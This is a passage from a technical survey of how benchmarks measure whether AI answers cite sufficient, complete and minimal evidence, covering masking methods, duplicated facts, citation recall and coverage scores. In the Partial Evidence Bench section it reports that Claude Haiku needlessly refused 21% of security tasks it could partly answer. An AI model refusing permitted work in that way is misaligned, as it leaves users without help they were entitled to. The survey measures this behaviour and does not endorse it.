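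One remedy is to add evidence later. According to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), the organisers of a competition on FEVER annotated any evidence that the competing systems retrieved but the dataset lacked, and added the valid evidence to the test set. This recovers only evidence that some competitor found, so a later system can still lose points for finding valid evidence that no competitor did.

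*SciFact-Open* (2022) annotates a wider pool of claims paired with abstracts. One annotator looks at each pair, and a second checks it only if the first thinks it may contain evidence. The second check catches false positives, but nobody rechecks pairs that the first annotator wrongly dismissed.

### Evidence found by masking

A model chose the evidence in *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has about 296,000 questions on 237,000 page images, drawn from existing datasets, and marks the region of the page that supports each answer.

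A layout program first divides the page into elements such as paragraphs, tables and pictures. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then calculates the probability of the known answer, given the question and the page. It repeats the calculation with each element covered in turn. The element that lowers this probability most when covered becomes the reference evidence.

The calculation uses perplexity, ρ, which is low when the model finds the answer probable. The score of an element Q is:

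Δ(Q) = log ρ(page with Q covered) − log ρ(full page)

Log perplexity is the average log probability per token with the sign reversed, where a token is a word or part of a word. Δ(Q) therefore measures how far the average log probability falls when Q is covered. The pipeline discards a question if the best element scores below 0.1, a fall of about 10% in the typical token's probability, or if it leads the second best by less than 0.1.

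This method has trouble with evidence spread over several pieces. Suppose A, B and C from the net income example are paragraphs on one page. Covering A removes the only 2014 figure, but covering B does little because C repeats B. The method would probably mark only A, which is incomplete. Without C, covering A or B would harm the answer about equally, so the pipeline would probably discard the question. It could not return {A, B} in either case. De Grandis and colleagues designed the filters partly to remove answers that appear in several places or depend on scattered evidence, so the benchmark mostly covers questions that one element can answer.

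To check the results, three annotators marked the evidence for 100 examples from each source dataset. On DocVQA, a dataset of scanned documents, the chosen element matched the annotators' choice in 98.9% of the examples that passed the filters. The figure fell to 88.0% when the researchers counted an example as wrong if its original answer contained invented content.

They also used 1,600 examples to test whether the chosen region was sufficient and necessary. They showed two models either that region alone (the evidence-only test) or the page without it (the evidence-masked test). As a control, they covered a random region of the same size. The table gives the change in average log probability per token compared with the full page.

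| What the model sees | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the marked region | +0.061 | +0.107 |
| Everything except the marked region | −0.914 | −0.714 |
| Everything except a random region | −0.232 | −0.178 |

Covering the marked region reduced the typical token's probability to about 40% of its former value for Qwen and 49% for InternVL. The answer was on average slightly more probable when only that region was visible than when the full page was.

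The Qwen result is weak evidence of necessity because the pipeline selected regions for having this effect on Qwen. The pipeline did not use InternVL to select regions, so InternVL's result is more informative. Covering the marked region made the answer less probable for InternVL in 88.9% of cases. However, InternVL's gain from seeing only the evidence came mostly from DocVQA, and the average gain without DocVQA was about +0.03.

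### Testing reference evidence with a reader model

Benchmark makers can also test marked evidence by giving it to a model and seeing whether the model can answer the question. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about company documents. GPT-5.6 Sol writes the questions and quotes the supporting text, and a program confirms that each quotation appears word for word in its source. Claude Opus 5 then acts as the reader in three probes.

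Let G be the reference evidence for a question, and let D be three other passages chosen because they share the most words with it. The reader's result, *r*, is 1 if it answers correctly from what it sees and 0 otherwise. The probes are:

- Sufficiency = questions with *r*(G) = 1 / all questions tested
- Uniqueness = sufficient questions with *r*(D) = 0 / all sufficient questions
- Necessity = evidence units whose removal from G makes the reader wrong / all evidence units in sufficient questions

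In the net income example, {A, B} is sufficient and its necessity is 2/2, because a competent reader needs both passages. If the makers had marked {A, B, C}, only removing A would make the set insufficient, and necessity would drop to 1/3.

However, the uniqueness probe would miss the copy. A reader given C and D without A has no figure for 2014 and can't answer, so the question passes as unique even though C can replace B. The probe detects only passages from which a reader can answer the question without help from the reference evidence.

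The table shows CoverSynth's results, with those for human-made questions in brackets where comparable figures exist.

| Documents | Sufficiency | Uniqueness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company wiki (ERAG-Bench) | 0.70 (0.64) | 0.99 (1.00) | 0.58 (0.64) |
| Legal files (Harvey FK) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| IBM support notes (TechQA) | 0.72 (0.61) | 0.96 (0.96) | 0.67 |
| Federal regulations (eCFR) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
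| Fictional company policies (RepLiQA) | 0.91 (0.90) | 0.90 (0.97) | 0.49 |

The reader failed on 39% of the human-made TechQA questions even with the marked evidence. Sharma and colleagues caution that this figure also depends on the reader, so it isn't an estimate of the annotators' error rate. Uniqueness was lowest for the legal files, where different clients' documents contain near-duplicate text.

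The reader didn't need 33% to 51% of CoverSynth's evidence units when they were removed one at a time. Some of these units are probably redundant. Others, such as a passage that spells out an abbreviation, may help a system find the answer even though the reader doesn't need them once it has the final passage. The paper also gives results for a rival generator, MiRAGE, but according to its appendix the two shouldn't be compared, because MiRAGE marks whole chunks of text as evidence and removing a chunk is a different test from removing a short quotation.

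### One fact in several places

Copies cause problems when a benchmark compares a system's evidence with a single reference. Precision is the share of the cited units that are in the reference, recall is the share of the reference that the system cites, and F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). Suppose {A, B} is the only reference for the net income question. A system that cites {A, C} has complete and minimal evidence, but it scores only 0.5 on both precision and recall because A is the only passage it shares with the reference.

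| Evidence cited | F1, only {A, B} accepted | F1, C accepted in place of B |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| {A, C} | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| {B} | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With the single reference, the system even scores lower than one that cites only B, which is incomplete evidence. Accepting C corrects this. But {A, B, C} then gets full marks even though one of its passages is unnecessary, so the corrected score doesn't measure minimality.

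*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often this happens. It examines 420 questions from two benchmarks on long documents with charts and tables. MMLongBench-Doc marks the pages that contain the evidence. MMDocRAG gives a system 15 candidate quotes (text or images) and marks the ones it should cite.

#### Fact units and equivalent evidence

The paper starts from fact units, the individual facts needed to derive an answer. The net income question has two, the 2014 and 2015 figures. Any region of the document that establishes a fact unit by itself is an instance of it. Instances that the benchmark's makers didn't mark are copies.

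A strict copy gives the same value for the same thing, as "fully 92%" does for "92%". A loose copy supports the same conclusion less precisely, as "about a third" does for "33%". Regions that establish a fact only when combined are not copies, and neither is a pointer such as "see page 16". The paper also uses the label "contextual gold" for marked evidence that states none of the required facts, such as a table caption.

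The equivalent evidence set for a fact consists of its reference instances and all strict copies of them. In the example, the set is {A} for 2014 and {B, C} for 2015, and a system has complete evidence if it cites at least one instance from each set. Recording evidence by fact is more compact than listing every valid combination. For three facts with two instances each, it takes six entries instead of eight complete sets.

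The format has no place for a sentence that says income grew 20%. That sentence would establish the answer by itself, but it gives neither year's figure, so it isn't an instance of either fact. FEVER's alternative sets could include it.

#### How the researchers found copies

Claude did all the annotation, following a written protocol. It identified the facts behind each answer, checked the marked pages, and searched the document by words and numbers for other instances of those facts. Two people then independently re-annotated 30 questions from each benchmark without seeing Claude's labels. Claude had found a strict copy for half of these questions and none for the other half.

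The two reviewers agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). They confirmed the copies in all 15 MMLongBench-Doc questions and in 13 of the 15 MMDocRAG questions, and considered the copies in the other two loose. But in each benchmark, they both found copies in 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had labelled copy-free. One missed copy was a label on a bar in a chart, which a text search couldn't find. The researchers' earlier second search had found no missed copies, but it relied on the same text.

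#### How common copies are

In the main MMLongBench-Doc sample, 19.5% of questions had a strict copy outside the reference evidence. In MMDocRAG, 28.1% of questions had an unmarked candidate quote that established a required fact by itself. These figures exclude questions that depend on the whole document, such as those asking how many charts it contains.

The true rates are probably higher because Claude missed some copies. Correcting for these raises the estimates to 30–33% and 34–36%, but the correction relies on only 15 questions per benchmark. For MMLongBench-Doc, uncertainty in the miss rate alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 50%. A smaller sample that the researchers used to develop their protocol gave 42.6%, and they can't fully explain the difference.

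Copies were most common in documents that repeat information by design. Across both MMLongBench-Doc samples, 54% of questions about financial reports had one, compared with 4% for tutorial slides. In just over half of the affected questions in the main sample, a copy was in a different form from the reference evidence, typically a sentence repeating a value from a chart.

The audit also found that the marked pages were wrong for 12 of 220 MMLongBench-Doc questions, sometimes because the benchmark's creators had confused printed page numbers with positions in the PDF.

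#### Effects on retrieval and citation scores

Yuan and colleagues first re-scored four search tools that rank a document's pages. They used recall@1, the share of questions for which the top-ranked page contains all the required evidence. On the 46 questions whose evidence has a strict copy on another page, counting copies as correct raised recall@1 by 13 to 24 percentage points. Recall@1 for BM25, a standard keyword method, rose from 19.6% to 43.5%.

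Across all 208 usable questions, the gain was only 3 to 5 points. Correcting the benchmark's wrong page labels added 5 to 10 points, so those errors distort its overall scores about as much as copies do, or more.

They then re-scored the quotes cited by 91 systems on MMDocRAG. The revised score accepts strict copies as valid citations and doesn't penalise a system for omitting a marked quote if its other citations establish the same facts. Among the 65 systems with an original F1 of at least 0.5, the revised score reversed the order of 11.4% of pairs.

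In 46% of questions, some of the marked quotes repeat each other, so the original score rewards a system for citing every repetition. Under the revised score, GPT-4.1 stayed first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 20th to 4th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited nearly five quotes per question, while the fine-tuned Qwen models cited about two or fewer. These are older models, so the changes are better evidence about the scoring than about current systems.

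The result doesn't depend heavily on Claude's labels. When the researchers replaced those labels with human judgements on the reviewed questions, about 10% of orderings still reversed. However, about two fifths of the reversed pairs had originally differed by less than 0.01, so many reversals were between almost tied systems.

#### What masking can establish

If a fact appears more than once, covering the reference region still leaves it available elsewhere. To measure how this affects masking tests, Yuan and colleagues gave four models six pages that included both the reference evidence and a copy. For the questions each model answered correctly, they then covered either the reference region alone or every instance of the fact they had found.

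| Model | Correct answers | Survive with reference covered | Survive with all instances covered | Survive the first mask but not the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

The main result, in the last column, is that 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when only the reference region was covered but failed when every known instance of the fact was covered. Covering the reference region alone would wrongly suggest that these answers didn't need the fact. Covering random text of the same total area changed at most about 10% of answers.

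The samples are small, and the researchers chose inputs that contained a copy. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol also failed a validity check the researchers had set in advance, because too many of their answers survived masking on questions that supposedly had no copy. In most of those cases, the fact was elsewhere in the input, for example in a picture. Such answers survive both masks, so they can't have inflated the last column.

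The paper separates three questions that people often confuse when they interpret masking:

- **Is the region necessary?** Cover B in the net income example. The answer survives because C gives the same figure, so B is unnecessary.
- **Does the answer depend on the fact?** Cover both B and C. If the answer now fails, it depended on the 2015 figure.
- **Which instance did the model read?** Neither test can show whether the model took the figure from B or C.

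A region can be valid evidence even if it isn't necessary, so a benchmark that builds its reference evidence by masking single regions may reject valid evidence or discard the question. CiteVQA also used masking to identify crucial evidence, but Yuan and colleagues haven't audited it.

The part of DocAttriBench that comes from MMLongBench-Doc retains 68% of the single-page questions without copies but only 37% of those with copies. The benchmark's filter was designed to remove repeated information, which may explain the difference, but the filtering records needed to confirm this weren't available. Of the 45 retained regions that could be checked, 40 covered the right evidence.

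Finding copies automatically would make masking more reliable. The researchers had Qwen2.5-VL-7B state the fact in the reference region, then check other regions for the same fact. When they covered the reference region and every region the model accepted, the share of correct answers that survived fell to between 32% and 38% in three models, compared with 20% to 24% when they covered the annotated copies instead. But across whole documents, the method found only about half of the pages with copies, below the researchers' 70% target. It can improve a masking test, but at that level it can't replace a careful search for copies when someone builds a benchmark.

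## Completeness: is all the needed evidence there?

Evidence can be incomplete because the system never finds a passage it needs, or because it uses a passage without citing it. Some of the measures below therefore examine the passages the model receives, and others examine the ones it cites.

### Three measures, from lenient to strict

Any passage that helps support the claim counts toward citation recall. Evidence recall requires passages that cover the facts in the reference evidence, while full-set recovery requires every piece of the reference evidence itself.

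*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines citation recall for ALCE, a benchmark of 3,000 questions. A system searches a large text collection, writes an answer and cites up to three 100-word passages for each sentence. A classifier then checks whether a sentence's cited passages, taken together, entail it. The sentence scores 1 if they do, and 0 if they don't or if it has no citation. The answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences. Because the classifier checks the passages together, A and B can jointly support the net income claim.

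*AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines evidence recall as the fraction of reference units that the system's evidence covers. For each unit, a judge model checks whether some passage in that evidence contains the key facts, so a copy of the unit should count.

*More Context, Same Budget* (Nguy, 2026) uses full-set recovery to compare two ways of retrieving evidence for HotpotQA. A question scores 1 if the retrieved text contains all of its official supporting facts, and 0 otherwise.

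The table applies the three measures to the net income example, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes and that the benchmark's makers marked {A, B}.

| Evidence | Citation recall | Evidence recall | Full-set recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| {D} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| {A, C} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Evidence recall gives {B} a score of 0.5, although B alone proves nothing about growth. Average recall therefore can't distinguish a system that returns only B for every such question from one that returns {A, B} half the time and nothing otherwise. Both score 0.5, but the first never establishes an answer, while the second establishes half of its answers.

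Partial credit is still useful because it shows how close a system came and softens the effect of mistakes in the reference evidence. Full-set recovery does neither. It scores {A, C} at 0 because C isn't the marked passage, and it would also fail a system that retrieved only the four necessary sentences for the Mother Love Bone question, because the crowd worker marked five.

ALCE's results are old, but one shows that completeness can vary while accuracy hardly changes. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% when it answered from five retrieved passages. When it answered from memory and a search tool then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, citation recall fell to 26.7%, although these answers contained almost as many of the expected facts (38.3% compared with 40.4%). On questions that ask for a long explanation, about half of the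 output from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support.

### When the evidence is spread over several documents

AuthTrace shows how quickly retrieval becomes incomplete when an answer needs more than one document. It has 2,099 questions about 860 works by five modern Chinese prose writers. Each writer returns to the same themes in the same style, so many passages look relevant without supporting the answer. A language model wrote the questions and marked the evidence. People checked 200 of the questions and found 97% valid.

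Wu and colleagues tested five systems that select passages for a model to answer from. Flat RAG fetches the chunks of text most similar to the question, HippoRAG2 follows links in a graph built from the text, and LLM-Wiki organises the text by theme in advance. Mem0 and EverMemOS store condensed memories of the text. The table shows evidence recall by how many documents the answer needs.

| System | One document | Two | Three or more |
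|---|---|---|---|
| Flat RAG | 91.0% | 54.9% | 31.9% |
| HippoRAG2 | 95.1% | 83.0% | 65.4% |
| LLM-Wiki | 95.1% | 82.0% | 67.8% |
| Mem0 | 83.5% | 41.4% | 25.7% |
| EverMemOS | 81.8% | 74.1% | 54.5% |

These are partial scores, so the share of questions with complete evidence is probably lower. If a system found each of three units independently 65% of the time, it would find all three for 27% of questions.

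Evidence recall closely tracked answer correctness, with a correlation of 0.96 across systems and question groups. The correlation doesn't seem to come from harder questions lowering both scores, because the published averages also give a correlation above 0.9 within each of the three groups, although each group has only five systems. Both scores also rose when Flat RAG fetched 15 chunks instead of 5, with evidence recall going from 67.2% to 76.7% and answer correctness from 54.8 to 61.4 out of 100. But complete evidence did not guarantee a good answer, since the model scored 77.4 when given exactly the reference evidence.

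Fetching more text isn't always possible, because a model can read only a limited amount and longer inputs cost more. Nguy therefore gave both of his methods the same limits on the number of items and the amount of text, and started both from the same keyword ranking. The simple method took items from the top of the ranking. The alternative took some top items and filled the remaining space with material linked to them.

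The alternative recovered all the supporting facts for 58.3% of 7,405 HotpotQA questions, compared with 34.5% for the simple method. Nearly all the gain came from bridge questions, where one passage reveals what to look for next. For example, a reader must identify the band member before looking up his former band. Recovery rose by 28.7 percentage points on bridge questions but only 4.2 points on questions that compare two things. The alternative also missed some supporting facts on 192 questions where the simple method had found them all.

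Nguy did not test whether the extra evidence led to better answers. He also withheld details of how the alternative divides its budget, so other researchers can't rerun the retrieval, although an independent check recomputed the results from the stored outputs. The study is mainly useful here for showing how low the strict score can be. With the simple method, the evidence for about two thirds of the questions lacked at least one marked fact before any model tried to answer them.

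### Right answers with too few citations

A model that receives all the evidence may still cite only part of it. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) calls this citation failure and distinguishes it from response failure, in which the answer is wrong and no citation could support it. In the paper's example, someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A model that gives this date but cites only the second document has answered correctly but cited incomplete evidence.

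Their benchmark, CiteControl, varies the type of reasoning an answer requires and whether a document contains the answer word for word. An answer may need a single document, a chain of documents (as in the Kinshasa example) or a combination of facts, such as the dates of two events when the question asks how much time passed between them. The report on the coup contains the answer word for word, but the document that names the capital does not.

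The benchmark draws on four datasets, with about 20 documents for each question:

- RepliQA needs one document, which contains the answer word for word.
- BoolQ-M also needs one document, but the answer is yes or no.
- MuSiQue needs a chain of two to four documents.
- NeoQA needs a chain or a combination, using invented news articles.

The main score, filtered recall, is the share of the reference documents that appear among a model's first few citations, counting only the questions the model answered correctly. The limit on citations prevents a model from scoring well by citing everything. The table shows some of the 18 models.

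| Model | MuSiQue: correct answers | MuSiQue: filtered recall | NeoQA: correct answers | NeoQA: filtered recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.6% | 49.1% | 52.8% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.4% | 76.1% | 84.8% | 81.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.8% | 74.2% | 86.0% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 64.5% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.6% | 87.0% | 96.1% | 93.8% |

When one document was enough, every model with at least 3 billion parameters scored above 95%, even if the answer was only "yes" or "no". Models had trouble when the answer needed several documents. They usually cited the one that contained the answer but often missed the earlier links in the chain. Most cited too few documents, and some of their citations were wrong. For most models, recall was better on questions that combine two facts than on chains, perhaps because the combined questions had no single document that contained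 the final answer and drew attention away from the others.

Filtered recall gives partial credit for incomplete evidence, so GPT-5.2's 87.0% on MuSiQue means that the evidence for its correct answers lacked 13% of the needed documents on average. An incomplete set lacks at least a quarter of the needed documents and at most all of them, so anywhere between 48% and 87% of the correct answers could have had complete evidence.

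The filter also has a drawback, because each model's score covers a different set of questions, and a weak model's set may contain mostly easy ones. In the extreme case, Qwen3-0.6B answered 1.1% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, so its filtered recall of 50% is based on fewer than 30 questions.

### Checking whether retrieved material is sufficient

CiteControl needs a known answer and reference evidence, which a system in everyday use doesn't have. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that needs only the question and the retrieved text. The text is sufficient context if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. In the net income example, {A, B} is sufficient context but {B} is not.

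The judge must decide whether the text establishes an answer to the question. Unlike a judge of support, it isn't given an answer to check. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. It would be enough if the text also said that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. The text can be complete even if the answer it establishes is false. If it gives conflicting answers, it must also provide a way to choose between them.

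Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. A smaller model, FLAMe, reached 88%. FLAMe can take only short inputs, so Joren and colleagues split the context into chunks and counted the context as sufficient if any one chunk was. This method would probably mislabel the context as insufficient if A and B fell into different chunks.

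Using Gemini's labels, the researchers found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, did well with sufficient context but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. Leading models also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context. They got some of these questions wrong without any context, so an incomplete text can supply part of the answer while the model supplies the rest. A system that refused to answer whenever its evidence was incomplete would lose these correct answers, but a reader could not fully check them against the retrieved text alone.

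Gemini also labelled 55.4% of the MuSiQue sample as having insufficient context. This is puzzling because the sample came from the questions that MuSiQue's makers consider answerable from the supplied passages, and Buchmann and Gurevych chose the dataset partly because it marks complete evidence. Either many of the sets marked as complete leave gaps for the reader to fill, or Gemini is too strict with long chains of reasoning. The 115 labelled cases came from other datasets, so they don't show which explanation is right. If the marked sets do have gaps, some citations that CiteControl counts as complete do not fully establish the answer.

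### Recognising that evidence is missing

Sometimes the missing evidence exists but the system has no permission to read it. *Partial Evidence Bench* uses invented documents to test this in business takeovers, compliance audits and security incidents. In 58 of its 72 tasks, the permitted documents are not enough for a full answer.

In one task, an agent has to say whether a deal should proceed, given a company's liabilities. The documents it can read describe the deal as supportable and report no serious problem. A restricted annex reveals an uninsured liability, which changes the correct recommendation from "proceed with caution" to "block". The agent can't read the annex, but one of its documents states that restricted material exists, so it should withhold a recommendation and report what is missing.

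The main measure is the unsafe-completeness rate:

unsafe-completeness rate = incomplete tasks where the response appears complete and lacks a correct report of the gap / all incomplete tasks

A simple program that answered from the permitted documents and never mentioned a gap presented incomplete answers as complete 100% of the time in all three settings. On the takeover tasks, Claude Haiku did this in 6 of 21 cases and GPT-4o in 1, while Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B never did.

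A model that called every answer incomplete would never overclaim, but it wouldn't be useful. The benchmark therefore also scores the answer and the description of what evidence is missing, and counts needless refusals. In the security tasks, Claude Haiku never overclaimed but refused in 21% of the cases where it could have given a partial answer.

The tasks are easier than many real ones in one respect, because a document mentions the restricted material. An agent without such a hint might have no way to know anything was missing. A reader could not detect the gap by checking citations either. In the takeover example, every citation could be accurate and support a cautious "proceed", and the recommendation would still be wrong.

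### Why support scores reward saying little

All the measures so far concern evidence, but an answer can have complete evidence and still omit most of what the reader needs. Gao and colleagues tried a system that copied the first two sentences of the best search result and cited that result. Its citation scores were almost perfect, but the answers covered few of the expected facts.

Measuring coverage exactly requires a list of the relevant facts. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1, where a program can produce this list from detailed published timing data. The paper derives 7,253 decisions from 157 races, along with the facts that an explanation of each decision should contain. For a driver's tyre strategy, these facts are the number of stops, the laps on which they took place, the changes of tyre type and the finishing position.

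In Santillana's setup, a model receives the data and explains the decision. He scores support, which he also calls faithfulness or precision, as the share of the model's claims that the data confirm. Coverage is the share of listed facts that the model states correctly. A model can get a perfect support score by stating one safe fact, but F1, computed here from support and coverage, falls sharply if either is low.

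The paper's headline result holds only in Portuguese, where Grok 4.3 had the best support score (0.89) but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and came last on F1. In English, Grok covered 0.84 of the facts and came first on F1.

| Model | Language | Support | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | English | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| Grok 4.3 | Portuguese | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
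| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Portuguese | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5.5 | English | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 |
| GPT-5.5 | Portuguese | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |

These figures come from a sample of 207 decisions, and a content filter blocked about a third of the English inputs for Grok. Even so, support scores in the table differ by less than 0.1, while coverage ranges from 0.46 to 0.84. In every language, the ranking by support differed from the ranking by F1. Santillana found a similar but weaker pattern in weather forecasts, where there are fewer facts to leave out.

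Santillana tested whether the models left out facts because they didn't know they should be thorough. He asked five of them, in English, to state every fact they could support. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. He concludes that the low coverage was not due to the prompt and that the models added words without adding the important facts. But support did not fall for any of the five, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. He also reports that failed calls to the model that extracts claims had set coverage scores to zero before he fixed the problem. The fall in coverage is strange enough that someone should repeat the test before relying on it.

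The list of facts is complete only for the types of fact the program looks for. In one case, a model named a driver's teammate and credited him with a role in the title fight, though neither detail was in the data. The scoring program had no category for such claims, so the response got a perfect support score.

### GAMUT: scoring answers that can vary

Most questions have no such list, and two good answers may contain different facts. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, most taken with smart glasses. For example, someone might look at a dish and ask what it is and how to make it.

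Each question has a rubric with two levels. The upper level describes a good answer as a set of items, which can be:

- single facts
- strict lists, where the answer needs every entry, such as the main ingredients of a dish
- flexible lists, where it needs only enough entries, such as dishes that use an ingredient
- processes, where the order of the steps matters
- relationships, such as how one option compares with another

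Each item is also classed as critical, valuable or useful as context. Fixed rules then turn the items into the lower level, a list of checks that a judge model can apply one at a time. For example, a critical flexible list of seven dishes becomes one critical check that the answer names at least two of them, plus seven valuable checks, one for each dish, so an answer that names more than two earns extra credit.

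The judge decides whether the answer meets, partly meets, misses or contradicts each check. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of each verdict, the score for one level of importance is:

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

An answer that meets six of ten checks and misses four scores 0.60. If it contradicts one of those four instead, the score falls to 4/11, or 0.36, so a contradiction lowers the score more than an omission. The final score weights critical checks at 0.6, valuable ones at 0.3 and context at 0.1.

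Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 14 models, at 58.7%. It met 55.2% of the checks, missed 29.2%, contradicted 4.1% and partly met the rest. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% and missed 42.0%. Every model missed more checks than it contradicted. Some of the difficulty came from recognising the object in the photograph. When the question named the object, Gemini's score rose to 73.7%, and most other models gained 10 to 20 points.

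Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, used as judges, ranked all the models identically and gave them scores within 1.8 points of each other. This rules out the ranking being due to a judge favouring its own family of models, but the rubrics could still favour Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the first version of the questions and rubrics, which people then revised. If the rubrics still lean towards facts that Gemini tends to mention, any judge that follows them will favour Gemini's answers. Gemini models got the two highest scores. They may simply be better at this task, but Chen and colleagues don't report a test with rubrics from another model.

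GAMUT scores only what the answer contains. Web pages support the rubric, but the model doesn't have to cite any evidence, so an answer can score high whether or not a reader could check it.

### Comparing an answer with a set of sources

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of work. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, instead compare an answer with a set of source texts and look for relevant facts that it leaves out. The score is the number of covered facts divided by the number of covered and missing facts. They tried three ways of finding these facts:

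- The inference method splits the answer and the sources into single statements, discards irrelevant ones, and counts a source statement as covered if something in the answer entails it.
- The question-and-answer method writes questions about the texts, answers them from each text separately, and compares the answers.
- The end-to-end method gives everything to one model and asks it to list the covered and missing facts.

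With 10 statements from the answer and 50 from the sources, the inference method makes 3,450 comparisons. It also judges each pair of statements without the surrounding text, which probably explains why it was the least accurate.

The researchers tested the methods on sources that contradict each other and responses known to reflect one side, both or neither. The best end-to-end version gave scores consistent with the sides each response reflected in 85% of checks, and the best question-and-answer version did so in 81%. The end-to-end method depended more on the choice of model, and irrelevant material in long texts seemed to affect it more. The question-and-answer method was steadier and gave more detail about what was missing.

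The two methods agree more on how models rank than on their scores. On 500 questions from Reddit, each with three web pages as sources, gpt-oss-120b scored highest of five models for completeness with both methods. But its score was 0.71 with the question-and-answer method and 0.83 with the end-to-end method, probably because the question-and-answer method splits the texts into more facts. A statement such as "the answer covers 83% of the facts" therefore means little unless the reader knows which method was used.

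### Omitted contrary evidence

An answer can also omit evidence that counts against it. Suppose the company in the net income example later corrected its accounts, and passage E gives its 2015 net income as 550 million instead of 600 million, which makes growth 10%, not 20%. A system that cites only A and B still has complete evidence for its claim of 20%. It would get full scores on all three measures at the start of this section if the makers had marked {A, B} as the needed evidence.

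The methods of Dejl and colleagues can detect this. If E is among the sources, the score falls because the answer omits a relevant fact, the 550 million figure. The score would not fall if the answer reported both figures and explained the correction.

However, these methods score the omission like any other. The inference method identifies contradictions but doesn't use them in the score. If an answer covers nine of ten relevant facts and omits only the corrected figure, it scores 0.9, the same as if it had left out a harmless detail. The list of missing facts is therefore a better guide than the score to whether an answer is one-sided.

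They also don't account for how reliable the sources are. If E came from an unreliable website instead of the company, an answer that rightly left it out would be penalised just as much. Dejl and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using only trustworthy sources, but whoever chooses the sources must then do the hardest part of the judging.

The sufficient-context test handles the conflict differently. If E only gave another figure, the context would be insufficient, since nothing would show which figure to believe. If E explicitly corrects B, the context is sufficient and supports 10%. But the test examines the retrieved text, not the answer, so it would not detect that the system had cited A and B and ignored E.

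### Can a list of relevant facts ever be complete?

The main objection to coverage scores is that an open question has no definite list of facts an answer should contain. Someone who asks why a company's income grew might want two sentences or twenty pages. A list reflects its author's view of what matters, so an answer may lose points for leaving out something the reader didn't want.

One early solution was to set a target number of facts instead of using a list. Dejl and colleagues describe a score that divides the number of verified facts in the answer by K, a target the researcher chooses, up to a maximum of 1. This doesn't require agreement about which facts matter, but it can't show what is missing, and a system could reach the target with trivial facts.

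Santillana responds by choosing subjects where the list follows from the data. That works for pit stops and weather records, but it excludes most questions people ask. Dejl and colleagues accept that no definite list exists and measure coverage relative to chosen sources. Their score has a clear meaning, but it can't detect that an answer omits a fact if none of the sources contains it. In their Reddit test, a fact could count as missing only if it appeared in one of three web pages.

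GAMUT's flexible lists address the objection more directly, because they don't require any particular fact. ALCE used a simpler version of the idea, giving full recall on list questions once an answer contained five correct entries. But GAMUT gives no credit for a dish outside the seven in its rubric, so an answer that names two other valid dishes fails the critical check. The threshold of two is also a judgment call.

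The objection is therefore strongest against absolute scores. Gemini's 58.7% shows how its answers did on one set of rubrics, not what share of the facts they should have contained. The objection is weaker when the same list is used to compare systems, provided the list doesn't favour one of them, and weaker still when a reader can look at a particular missing fact and decide whether it matters.

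## Minimality: is any of the evidence unnecessary?

A system can raise its completeness scores by citing more. In the net income example, {A, B, C, D} gets full marks on all three completeness measures, although C only repeats B, and D only gives the headcount. Minimality measures penalise such unnecessary evidence.

Each unnecessary citation gives the reader another passage to read and can make a weak source harder to spot. Suppose one of eight citations is bad, and a reader checks two at random. The reader will miss the bad one 75% of the time. If the system had cited only two passages, the reader could have checked both with the same effort.

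### Minimal and minimum sets

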